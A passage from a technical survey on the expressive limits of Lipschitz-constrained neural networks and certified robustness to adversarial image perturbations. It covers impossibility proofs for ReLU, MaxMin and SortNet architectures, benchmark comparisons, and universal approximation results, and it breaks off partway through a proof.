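The two-unit network for $|x|$ shows how the loss occurs. Dividing both weight matrices by $\sqrt2$ lowers its Euclidean bound to 1. The first matrix then multiplies a small change in $x$ by $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)$, a vector of length 1, so the size of the change is preserved. ReLU sets one of the two entries to zero, which reduces the size to 0.71 times the original. The second matrix multiplies the remaining entry by another $\frac{1}{\sqrt2}$, so the network has a slope of magnitude 0.5 and computes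 $|x|/2$.

Anil and colleagues studied single-output networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations act on each number separately, never decrease and never have a slope above 1. They proved that if the gradient norm of such a network equals 1 at almost every input, the network computes a linear function. Any nonlinear network of this kind therefore has a gradient norm below 1 on a non-negligible set of inputs.

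The proof starts from the chain rule, which writes the network's gradient as a product:

$$\nabla f = W_L\,D_{L-1}\,W_{L-1}\cdots D_1\,W_1 .$$

Each $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activations, which for ReLU are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. No factor can lengthen a vector, so the product has length 1 only if no factor shortens it. For the last row of weights $w$ and the slopes $d_i$ just before it, this means

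$$\|w\|^2-\|wD\|^2=\sum_i(1-d_i^2)\,w_i^2=0 ,$$

so $d_i=1$ wherever $w_i$ is not zero. Every unit that affects the output is on at almost every input and merely passes its input along. The last two layers therefore amount to a single linear layer, and the same argument removes the next activation, and so on down to the input.

The function $|x|$ is nonlinear and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so no ReLU network with a Euclidean layer-wise bound of 1 can compute it.

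Neumayer and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that in a ReLU network with layer norms of at most 1, at most one of the linear pieces can have the full slope of 1. This holds for every $p$-norm with $p>1$, including the Euclidean and maximum norms. It also rules out functions that are steep only in places, such as a triangular hat that rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 and is flat elsewhere. The limitation comes from the layer-wise bound rather than from ReLU itself. The same paper shows that ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function when the restriction applies instead to their true Lipschitz constant, which is hard to compute.

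Trained networks show signs of the same tension. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a Euclidean bound of 10 and found that the steepest slopes at the training images were closer to 8. Without a Lipschitz constraint, almost no hidden unit was on for more than 40% of the training images. As they tightened the constraint, more units stayed on most of the time. In the worst case, about 10% were on for every image, so those units did no nonlinear processing. Anil and colleagues considered this a significant compromise but said its effect on what the networks can represent was unclear.

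### Exact representation and approximation

The gradient argument rules out only exact representation. A network that computed $0.99\,|x|$ would not contradict the theorem, since its slope is never 1, and on the interval from −1 to 1 it would be wrong by at most 0.01, which hardly matters for a certificate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) criticize the theorem in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* because it excludes exact representation but gives no lower bound on the error. They add that the theorem can be extended to the maximum norm with some effort. They also doubt that gradient attenuation fully explains why such networks fail in that norm, because networks with an activation such as $|x|$, which preserves the slope, still cannot express some simple functions.

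Intrinsic variability does give a minimum error. Suppose a ReLU network with a maximum-norm bound of 1 comes within $\varepsilon$ of $|x|$ at the three points −1, 0 and 1. It must fall by at least $1-2\varepsilon$ over the first half of the interval and rise by at least as much over the second. By the same reasoning as for the alternating examples, its intrinsic variability is at least $4(1-2\varepsilon)$. The theorem allows at most 2, so

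$$4(1-2\varepsilon)\le 2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\tfrac14 .$$

The function $\frac12|x|+\frac14$ has a layer-wise bound of 1 and approximates $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$ with a worst-case error of exactly $\frac14$, and no network of any size with that bound does better. A network with a constant output of $\frac12$ would have a worst-case error of $\frac12$.

Neumayer and colleagues prove non-approximation in the maximum norm for inputs with any number of coordinates. By the 2018 theorem, the slope of a ReLU network with layer norms of at most 1 has a total variation of at most 2 along any unit line. If a sequence of such networks approaches some function uniformly, the limit cannot have a larger total variation than they do. A sawtooth with $2^j$ straight pieces of slope 1 or −1 has a total variation of $2(2^j-1)$, so with four or more pieces it is out of reach. (The sawtooth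 is necessary because this argument ignores the end slopes. Once they count, $|x|$ is enough.)

"Cannot approximate" means only that the error cannot become arbitrarily small. If the teeth of a sawtooth have height $h$, a constant function can approximate it to within $h/2$, which may be tiny. The absolute value is a more informative example because the error in approximating it is half that of a constant function.

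Later papers do not always distinguish between the impossibility of exact representation and the impossibility of approximation. Anil and colleagues write that ReLU networks cannot "approximate" even the simplest Lipschitz functions, but their theorem for the Euclidean norm concerns exact representation, and the rest of their evidence is experimental. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) cites the 2018 and 2019 papers together to support the claim that layer-wise constraints can restrict ReLU networks even for the absolute value. In the maximum norm, this is true of both exact representation and approximation. In the Euclidean norm, every network leaves some error, but larger networks can make it as small as desired.

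Anil and colleagues measured how quickly the error shrinks, using pairs of probability distributions for which the best 1-Lipschitz function is a cone of slope 1. They trained networks to maximize the difference between their average outputs on the two distributions, which is 1 for a perfect cone. For inputs with 128 coordinates, ReLU networks with Euclidean constraints scored 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven. With 512 coordinates, the scores were 0.46 and 0.49. Extra depth helped only a little, and these experiments cannot distinguish the limits of what networks of that size can represent from the limits of training.

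## Impossibility proofs for perturbations that change every pixel a little

No ReLU network with a layer-wise bound of 1 can compute the absolute value exactly, in either the Euclidean or the maximum norm. Goujon proved that in the Euclidean norm larger networks can make the error as small as desired, but in the maximum norm the error is at least 1/4 however large the network is. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues proved a limit that holds whichever activation the network applies to its units. On some very simple data, the largest radius that a layer-wise bound can certify shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of inputs.

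The maximum norm is the natural measure for an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. With a radius of 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by the full 8 steps produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$. That is about twelve times the usual Euclidean benchmark radius of 36/255. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than one brightness step.

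A network with good Euclidean certificates can therefore be weak against small changes to every pixel. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a Euclidean Lipschitz network that certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. It classified 68.8% correctly when an attacker could change every value by up to 2/255, but only 21.0% when the limit was 8/255.

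### OR as a test case

Suppose every input is a list of $d$ zeros and ones. Any two different lists are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, however many positions differ, because each differing position differs by exactly 1. A function that compares an input's distances to the nearest example of each class therefore certifies every example at a radius of 1/2, however the examples are labeled.

The theorem concerns networks in which the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most 1 and the activation acts on each number separately without stretching distances, so their layer-wise bound in the maximum norm is at most 1. The labels come from a symmetric Boolean function, whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as OR (at least one 1), AND (all 1s), majority, or parity (an odd number of 1s). For every non-constant function of this kind, Zhang and colleagues construct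 a data set on which no such network can certify all the examples at a radius above $\frac{1}{2d}$.

The proof is easiest to follow for OR. Form $d$ pairs, each consisting of the all-zero input $u$ and an input $v$ with a single 1, in a different position each time. The two members of a pair always have different labels. Now take a unit $h$ in the first layer, with weights $w_j$, and add up how much its output changes over all the pairs:

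$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}|h(u)-h(v)|\;\le\;\sum_j|w_j|\sum_{\text{pairs}}|u_j-v_j|\;\le\;\max_j\sum_{\text{pairs}}|u_j-v_j|\;=\;1 .$$

The first inequality holds because the activation does not stretch distances, and the second because the weights add up to at most 1. The total is 1 because each position changes in exactly one pair. The outputs of the first layer are the inputs of the second, so the same limit applies to every later unit, including the final score.

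To certify a radius $r$, the score must be at most $-r$ at the all-zero input and at least $r$ at the other member of each pair. It therefore has to change by at least $2r$ in each of the $d$ pairs, so

$$2rd\le 1,\qquad\text{and}\qquad r\le\frac{1}{2d}.$$

With two inputs, the limit is 0.25, and the three examples (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are enough to produce this limit. With 100 inputs, the limit is 0.005 and it takes 101 examples to produce it, although the examples are still far enough apart to allow a radius of 0.5. The limits for AND are the same, by the same argument with zeros and ones exchanged, so each pair consists of the all-ones input and an input with a single 0.

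A network with no hidden layer already reaches the limit for OR, so more layers or units cannot improve on it. The linear score $\frac1d(x_1+\dots+x_d)-\frac{1}{2d}$ is $-\frac{1}{2d}$ at the all-zero input and $\frac{1}{2d}$ at every input with a single 1. The function $\max(x_1,\dots,x_d)-\frac12$ is also 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, but it separates the same examples with scores of −0.5 and 0.5. The network's margin is smaller because OR has to respond fully to any one of its inputs, while a unit whose weights add up to 1 can only give each of 100 inputs a weight of 0.01.

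The proof does not depend on ReLU, so the limit of $\frac{1}{2d}$ also holds for activations that avoid gradient attenuation. Neumayer and colleagues had shown that a suitable activation lets such networks approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of a single variable, but they left the case of several variables open. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows that no activation makes this possible for functions of two or more variables.

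For other symmetric functions, the proof uses all pairs of examples that differ in one position and lie on either side of a count at which the output changes. This data set can be enormous, with about $2\times10^{29}$ members for the majority of 100 inputs. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that $d+1$ examples are always enough to limit the radius to $\frac1d$, which is 0.01 for 100 inputs.

### From Boolean data to handwritten digits

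Zhang and colleagues think the theorem explains why such networks do poorly on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The theorem is less closely connected to these results than they suggest, because images of different digits differ in many pixels, and a network can add up small amounts of evidence from each.

The inequality in the proof gives a condition that applies to real images. If a network certifies every image in a set of pairs at radius $r$, where each pair has one image from each of two classes, then at least one pixel must differ by $2r$ or more on average over the pairs. At the MNIST benchmark radius of 0.3, some pixel would have to differ by at least 0.6 on average, however the images are paired. A pixel in the middle of the image might differ that much between zeros and ones. It is less obvious that any single pixel could do so between fours and nines, whose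 strokes shift from one writer to the next. Without measurements of these differences on MNIST, the theorem offers a plausible cause of the weak certificates but does not establish it.

### Approximating a maximum

A companion theorem turns the result for OR into one about continuous functions. On inputs between 0 and 1, any network of the same kind that tries to compute the largest of $d$ numbers is wrong somewhere by at least

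$$\frac12-\frac{1}{2d}.$$

The proof uses the same pairs of inputs. In at least one pair, the network's output changes by at most $\frac1d$, while the true maximum changes by 1. The errors at the two inputs must therefore add up to at least $1-\frac1d$, so the larger error is at least half of that.

The minimum error is 0.25 for two inputs and 0.495 for 100 inputs. A network that always outputs 1/2 has a worst-case error of 0.5, so the best network for 100 inputs is hardly better. A linear function again attains the minimum error. The theorem also covers the smallest of the numbers, the median, and every other order statistic (the $k$-th largest number for some $k$).

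These are worst-case errors. Zhang and colleagues show that there is always a cube with sides of 0.1 in which the error is at least 0.05 everywhere, but in 100 dimensions such a cube fills only $10^{-100}$ of the space. The theorem matters for classification only if the data lie where the error is large, as they do in the OR example.

### Units that take a maximum

The obstacle disappears if the units themselves can compute a maximum. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, introduced the maximum-distance unit

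$$y=\max_i|x_i-w_i|+b ,$$

where $w$ is the stored vector. This is the building block of the distance networks from the existence proofs, which are 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm without any limit on their weights. The same design fails in the Euclidean norm, because moving the input by $s$ can change many units by $s$ at the same time, and the Euclidean norm adds up their squares.

A single unit of this kind can compute OR. With both stored values and the constant $b$ set to −1, two inputs of 0 give $1-1=0$, and any input of 1 gives $2-1=1$. Setting a stored value to 2 negates that input, and setting it to 1/2 makes the unit ignore it. Since any Boolean function can be written as an OR of ANDs, and an AND is a negated OR of negated inputs, Zhang and colleagues conclude that two layers can compute every Boolean function exactly. Two layers can also compute every order statistic. Such networks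 may have to be very wide. For the median, the two-layer construction needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, although deeper networks need far fewer.

Sorting also gets around the obstacle. GroupSort, the activation that Anil and colleagues proposed, sorts the numbers within groups of units, and a group as large as the input yields every order statistic at once. GroupSort networks can approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions, but sorting large groups is slow and makes training difficult. In practice, researchers mostly use MaxMin, which sorts numbers in pairs.

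### How deep a MaxMin network must be

Sorting in pairs brings back a milder form of the limit. The larger of two numbers can respond to a change in either, so the total change over the pairs in the OR proof can double at each MaxMin activation, whereas an element-wise activation cannot increase it at all. A network with $M$ layers has $M-1$ such activations, and its error in approximating an order statistic is at least

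$$\frac12-\frac{2^{M-2}}{d},$$

no matter how wide it is. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. A four-layer MaxMin network therefore has an error of at least 0.495 in computing their maximum, and up to ten layers some error always remains. A depth proportional to $\log_2 d$ is sufficient, because pairs of MaxMin units can carry out the comparisons of a known fast sorting procedure.

Computing every Boolean function takes far more depth, in proportion to $d$ itself. On inputs of 0 and 1, a MaxMin network that computes a Boolean function exactly can do no more than a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit with $M$ layers and one output has fewer than $2^{M+1}$ gates, but Claude Shannon showed by a counting argument that most Boolean functions of $d$ inputs need on the order of $2^d/d$ gates. The depth $M$ therefore has to grow with $d$.

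Digit labels have much more structure than "most Boolean functions", which are essentially random tables of zeros and ones, so this does not mean that recognising digits takes hundreds of layers. The experimental evidence fits the theory but has other possible explanations. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a MaxMin network certified 79.0% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1 but only 2.0% at 0.3. Earlier MaxMin networks had at most four layers because deeper ones were hard to train, so the limits of shallow networks and the difficulty of training deep ones both contributed to these results.

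### SortNet

Zhang and colleagues designed SortNet to combine the advantages of maximum-distance units and full sorting. Each unit shifts its inputs by its own constants, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values total at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives a maximum-distance unit, and suitable constants and weights reproduce a GroupSort network.

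To avoid sorting during training, the practical version fixes the weights as a geometric series. If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest of the non-negative values $z_1,\dots,z_d$, the unit computes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}(1-\rho)\rho^{k-1}z_{(k)}=\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_i s_i z_i\Bigr],$$

where each $s_i$ is independently 0 with probability $\rho$ and 1 otherwise. In other words, the unit discards values at random and outputs the largest survivor. The $k$-th largest value is the output exactly when it survives and all $k-1$ larger ones do not, which happens with probability $(1-\rho)\rho^{k-1}$. The average output therefore equals the weighted sum, although no sorting takes place. The random mask also resembles dropout, a standard method against overfitting that switches off units at random.

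Certification must be deterministic, so after training the network computes the sum directly, using only the ten largest values. With $\rho=0.3$, the omitted terms add up to less than a hundred-thousandth of the largest value. The certificate remains valid because dropping weights cannot raise their total above 1.

In 2022, the best of eight SortNet runs certified 93.40% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3 (median 93.38%) and 40.39% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 (median 40.08%). On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, SortNet certified at best 9.54% at 1/255, compared with 8.73% for the strongest earlier method. The network classified only 14.79% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. This model was a hybrid, with an ordinary two-layer network on top of the SortNet layers, so its certificates did not depend on a Lipschitz bound alone.

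Better training also raised certified accuracy, so these results do not show that richer units alone were responsible. The original maximum-distance network certified 33.30% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. With the revised loss that Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2021, the same type of network reached 40.06%, almost exactly SortNet's median. Maximum-distance networks could already approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, so the gain of nearly seven points must have come from better training. But when the 2022 experiments kept the training method fixed, raising $\rho$ from 0 (a maximum-distance network) to about 0.3 often added more than five points. A richer unit may make a good function easier to find in training, even when the simpler unit could represent it.

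### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

SortNet's main deterministic competitor is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit as the input varies within the permitted radius. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates it with the function $2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, and ReLU raises the lower limit to 0, so the output lies between 0 and 2. The function's layer-wise Lipschitz bound and its value at the centre are both 2, so a Lipschitz certificate could only place the output between 0 and 4. Intervals are tighter here because they reflect where ReLU is flat near a particular input. The theorem on OR does not apply to networks trained this way, because the weights entering each unit can add up to more than 1.

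The strongest recent methods use intervals during training, often on only part of the permitted region or combined with simulated attacks. A complete verifier then checks the trained network for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Mao and colleagues compared the main methods under equal conditions in a benchmark whose final version appeared in 2025. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, then tuned the settings of several of these methods automatically. The table gives the highest certified accuracy from each work. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

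| Test images and radius | SortNet, 2022 | Interval training, Mao and colleagues | Interval training, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 93.95% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 64.41% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.41% | 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18% | 27.73% | 30.67% |

Interval training is now far ahead at the small radii and slightly ahead on MNIST, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet's 2022 figure is still about five points higher. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) raised SortNet's figure to 41.78% by adding ten million artificial images to the training data. The same approach raised its CIFAR-100 figure from 9.20% to 17.28%. They did not try larger SortNets, because the computation these fully connected networks need grows with the square of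 their width.

Randomized smoothing is competitive only at small radii because its Euclidean certificates must cover a radius $\sqrt d$ times as large to guarantee a given radius in the maximum norm. The best certified accuracies for smoothing that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2022 were 62.6% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 25.2% at 8/255. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a faster certification method but still describes maximum-norm radii as inherently small.

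Better verification would add little to the certified accuracy of the best networks at 8/255. The interval-trained network with 35.41% certified accuracy classified 36.02% of images correctly under a strong attack, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 0.6 points more. For SortNet, the corresponding figures are 40.39% and 41.50%. Higher certified accuracy therefore requires different networks. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a network trained against simulated attacks classified 42.48% of images correctly under a strong attack. Without an attack, it classified 78.95% correctly, compared with 54.84% for SortNet. But the verifier could not certify the attack-trained network on any of the first ten images within the time limit.

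Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at 8/255 has stalled and that the original interval method from 2018, when well tuned, performs about as well as its successors. They also warn that researchers in this field commonly tune settings on the test images. Tuning on separate validation images instead almost always gave worse results on CIFAR-10, so the published figures for interval training are probably somewhat too high.

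## Approximation proofs: networks that can represent every Lipschitz function

The last step of the 2018 argument required a family of networks that can represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and still have a tight bound. Several families now come close. Anil and colleagues found the first within months, by replacing ReLU with an activation that sorts. Goujon's theorem, from November 2026, shows that ReLU doesn't need to be replaced for the Euclidean norm, provided the networks can be as large as necessary.

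Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019) made the goal precise in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*. A family of networks is universal if, for every 1-Lipschitz function and every tolerance $\varepsilon$, it contains a 1-Lipschitz network that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function. The classical approximation theorems do not establish this property, because the networks they construct usually have very large Lipschitz constants. The theorems below concern inputs from a bounded region, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

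### A test for universality

Anil and colleagues adapted the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard tool for showing that simple functions can approximate all continuous ones. In their version, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions is universal if it has two properties:

1. For any two functions in the family, their pointwise maximum and minimum also belong to it.
2. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$, and any two values $a$ and $b$ that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, some function in the family equals $a$ at $x$ and $b$ at $y$.

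The proof approximates a target function $h$ by combining functions that each match it at two points. For a fixed point $x$ and any other point $y$, the second property gives a function that agrees with $h$ at both. Since neither function can change faster than its input, this function exceeds $h$ by at most $\varepsilon$ within a distance of $\varepsilon/2$ from $y$. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the region, so the minimum of the corresponding functions exceeds $h$ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere and equals $h$ at $x$. Repeating this for finitely many points $x$ and taking the maximum gives a function that is within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ everywhere.

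This argument gives no useful limit on network size. For an error of 0.1 on a unit cube, with distance measured in the maximum norm, the neighbourhoods have a radius of 0.05. Covering the cube then takes 10 points along each axis. With ten inputs, that is ten billion points, and the proof uses a function for every pair of them.

### Networks that sort

MaxMin networks pass the test if their layers are bounded in the maximum norm. For the first property, two networks process the input separately, and MaxMin is applied to their two outputs so that the larger or the smaller can be selected. If one network has fewer layers, added layers can pass its values along unchanged until the depths match. A linear function provides the second property.

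Putting networks side by side means stacking their first weight matrices on top of each other. This does not increase the maximum norm, because it adds rows without changing any row's sum. But it can increase the Euclidean norm. For example, stacking two single weights of 1 gives the column $\binom11$, whose Euclidean norm is $\sqrt2$. The proof therefore fails for networks with a Euclidean limit on every layer, and Anil and colleagues left open whether such MaxMin networks are universal.

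Their theorem allows any $p$-norm for measuring changes to the input, but this choice affects only the first weight matrix. For Euclidean changes, each row of that matrix must have a Euclidean length of at most 1. All later matrices must have a maximum norm of at most 1. Neumayer and colleagues warn that this generality "can be misleading", because practitioners rarely constrain the later layers in this way. The theorem still achieves much of the 2018 goal in both norms, since every score of such a network has an easily computed Lipschitz bound of 1. In the maximum norm, it also covers networks with several outputs.

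The depth can also be bounded. Cohen, Huster and Cohen proved that three layers are enough in the maximum norm if the activation sorts the whole layer. Any continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is a minimum of maxima of affine functions. The first layer can compute these affine functions in groups, adding a different large constant to each group so that the first sort orders the values within each group without mixing the groups. The second layer selects the largest value in each group and removes the constant. After another sort, the third layer selects the smallest of these values.

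One step of their written proof uses a linear function that can be too steep. For the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), its weights are 1 and 1, which gives a slope of 2 in the maximum norm. A linear function of only the coordinate in which the two inputs differ most can replace it and has a slope of 1, so the theorem still holds. Two layers do not seem to be enough. In their experiments, a three-layer network fitted a simple surface made of three planes well, but two-layer networks failed to fit it. They had no proof that two layers must fail.

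MaxMin and full sorting can express the same functions if depth is unlimited, because repeated swaps of neighbouring pairs can sort any list. At limited depth they perform very differently. In the cone experiments of Anil and colleagues with 512 inputs, ReLU networks scored at most 0.49 out of 1. MaxMin networks scored 0.72 with three layers and 0.88 with seven, while networks with full sorting scored 1.00 with three. However, full sorting did worst of the three at recognising handwritten digits, with a test error of 2.06% under a Euclidean constraint, compared with 1.54% for ReLU and 1.25% for MaxMin.

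### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

In the Euclidean norm, a network can compute MaxMin using only the absolute value. Consider the matrix

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns the axes by 45 degrees and reverses one of them. It maps a pair $(x,y)$ to its sum and its difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Taking the absolute value of the second entry and applying $R$ again gives

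$$\left(\frac{x+y+|x-y|}{2},\;\frac{x+y-|x-y|}{2}\right)=\bigl(\max(x,y),\,\min(x,y)\bigr).$$

For example, $R$ maps $(1,3)$ to $(2.83,-1.41)$. The absolute value makes this $(2.83,1.41)$, and the second application of $R$ gives $(3,1)$.

The matrix $R$ preserves Euclidean lengths, so its Euclidean norm is 1 and using it does not increase the layer-wise Lipschitz bound. Its maximum norm is larger, because the absolute values in each row add up to $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Using $R$ twice therefore doubles the bound, and scaling the matrices down to compensate would halve the output. Other matrices would not solve this problem, because Zhang and colleagues proved that networks with element-wise activations and a maximum-norm bound of 1 cannot closely approximate the larger of two numbers.

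Conversely, MaxMin can reproduce the absolute value without increasing the Lipschitz bound in either norm, since $|x|$ is the larger of $x$ and $-x$. On bounded inputs, the two activations are therefore equally expressive under Euclidean limits, but MaxMin is strictly more expressive under maximum-norm limits. MaxMin can also reproduce ReLU without increasing the bound in either norm, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is the larger of $x$ and 0.

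### Activations with more than two pieces

Before Goujon's proof, several groups tried to make element-wise activations more expressive. Neumayer and colleagues used linear splines, functions made of connected straight pieces, as activations and learned their shapes during training. They proved that networks using splines with three pieces can approximate anything that networks with other element-wise 1-Lipschitz activations can, under the same limit on the weights, in any $p$-norm. Three pieces are enough because any 1-Lipschitz function of one variable with finitely many straight pieces is a composition of 1-Lipschitz functions with at most three pieces each. For instance, the W-shaped function $\bigl||x|-1\bigr|$ has four pieces but uses only two absolute values.

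Prach and Lampert (2023) showed in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that an activation with two linear pieces is not enough for exact representation. Their example is an N-shaped function that rises with slope 1 until $x=-\frac12$, falls with slope −1 until $x=\frac12$, and then rises again. They proved that no network with ReLU, absolute value or MaxMin activations can compute this function on the whole line if every layer has Euclidean norm at most 1.

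The proof considers the first absolute value that has any effect, which acts on a unit with weight $\theta$ and folds the line at a point $x_0$. Two inputs equally far from $x_0$ on opposite sides produce the same value in that unit. If they are $\delta$ apart, the network's outputs for them differ by at most $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}\,\delta$, since no later layer can increase distances. But when $\delta$ is large, the N-function's values at the two inputs differ by almost $\delta$, because the function decreases only on a short interval in the middle.

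The contradiction requires inputs that are arbitrarily far apart. To test a bounded range, Prach and Lampert trained three-layer networks with 40 units per layer on inputs between −3 and 3. The networks with MaxMin or absolute value activations visibly failed to fit the N-function, and Prach and Lampert concluded that a good approximation "seems impossible, even when the inputs are bounded". Goujon's theorem shows that this is wrong. ReLU networks can approximate the N-function on that range as closely as desired, and so can MaxMin networks, since they can reproduce ReLU. The failure must have come from the networks' small size or from the training.

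Prach and Lampert's own activation is an N-shaped function with two trainable bends. With it, a network of width 2 with $k+5$ linear layers can exactly represent any 1-Lipschitz function of one variable that has $k$ bends. They compared it with MaxMin in image classification on three datasets and three types of layer, at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. The N-shaped activation gave higher certified accuracy in seven of the nine comparisons, but never by more than 0.9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with one type of layer, the starting values of the bends mattered far more. Certified accuracy was 60.7% when the activations started out equivalent to MaxMin and 51.2% when they started out as the identity. Prach and Lampert concluded that a lack of expressiveness may not be very important in practice.

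### Residual connections

Another approach keeps ReLU and changes how the layers connect. A residual layer adds its input back to whatever it computes. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

$$x\;\mapsto\; x-\tau\,W^{\!\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \|W\|_2\le1,\quad 0\le\tau\le2 .$$

The layer is 1-Lipschitz, although bounding the two terms separately would give a Lipschitz constant of up to 3. The same matrix appears twice, once transposed, so the layer is a step of gradient descent on a convex function. Such a step never moves two points further apart if it is short enough.

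A layer of this kind can compute MaxMin. Take $W=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1,\,1)$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$. At the input $(3,1)$ the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs zero, so the layer returns $(3,1)$. At $(1,3)$ it receives 1.41, and the layer subtracts $(-2,2)$, which again gives $(3,1)$. The residual connection still passes the input on where ReLU is flat, so the layer avoids gradient attenuation.

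Murari and colleagues proved two theorems for networks with one output, both in the Euclidean norm. The first allows unlimited width and depth and does not limit the first layer's norm. It covers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, which is hard to check. In practice, designers also limit the first layer's norm to 1, and the theorem does not show that such networks are universal.

The second theorem removes this problem and fixes the width at $d+3$ for $d$ inputs, which is 3,075 units for a CIFAR-10 image. The network keeps a copy of the input in $d$ units and works through the linear functions in a formula of maxima and minima one at a time, so its depth grows with their number. Two of the remaining units compare values and the third stores the best result so far. The limits on the weights use the Euclidean norm for the copy of the input as a block and combine it with the other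 units as in the maximum norm. This avoids the stacking problem, and the whole network is 1-Lipschitz even though some of its layers are not.

A classifier usually needs several scores. Separate networks could compute them, but a bound of 1 on each score certifies a radius of only $M/2$ for a margin $M$, while a joint bound of 1 on the whole vector of scores certifies $M/\sqrt2$, which is 41% larger. Murari and colleagues extended their first theorem to several outputs, but the networks in that version need not be 1-Lipschitz, so the theorem doesn't guarantee either radius. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described the case of several outputs as unknown.

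### Plain ReLU networks

Goujon, a co-author of the 2022 work on splines, settled it the following month. Let $f$ be any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, with any number of inputs and outputs. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and every bounded region, there is an ordinary ReLU network that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ on that region and whose weight matrices all have a Euclidean norm of at most 1. A large language model helped construct the proof, which is complete and has been checked by computer in the language Lean.

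**Finite samples.** Choose finitely many inputs $x_i$ so that every point of the region lies within $\varepsilon/3$ of one of them, and let $y_i=f(x_i)$. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network maps every $x_i$ to within $\varepsilon/3$ of $y_i$. Between any other input $x$ and its nearest sample, the network's output and $f$ each change by at most $\varepsilon/3$, so the total error at $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$. So it is enough to show that such a network can map finitely many points $x_i$ to their targets $y_i$.

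**Small rotations.** The network first adds zeros to each input, turning $x_i$ into $(x_i,0)$, and then moves it gradually towards $(0,y_i)$. The moves have to be gradual because they use a type of map that cannot turn by a right angle. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two points before a move and $\Delta'$ the difference afterwards. These maps always satisfy

$$\|\Delta'\|^2\le\langle\Delta',\Delta\rangle ,$$

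where the right-hand side is the inner product. If the map turns the difference by an angle $\theta$, its length must shrink by a factor of at least $\cos\theta$. A single turn of 90 degrees would shrink it to nothing. With $J$ turns of $\theta=\pi/(2J)$ each, the share of the original scale that remains is

$$\Bigl(\cos\frac{\pi}{2J}\Bigr)^{J}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\pi^2}{8J}\;\approx\;1-\frac{9.87}{8J}.$$

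| Number of turns | Angle of each turn | Scale that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0% |
| 2 | 45° | 50% |
| 10 | 9° | 88.3% |
| 100 | 0.9° | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.09° | 99.9% |

The targets are slightly too small, by about 1.2% after 100 turns. This agrees with the earlier impossibility proofs, which rule out an exact $|x|$ but allow $0.99\,|x|$.

**Proximal maps.** Each turn is a proximal map. For a convex function $\varphi$, the proximal map sends a point $v$ to the point $u$ that minimises $\varphi(u)+\frac12\|u-v\|^2$, a compromise between lowering $\varphi$ and staying close to $v$. The difference $v-u$ is then a slope of $\varphi$ at $u$. We can therefore take $\varphi$ to be the maximum of one linear function per sample, each with slope equal to the sample's old position minus its new one.

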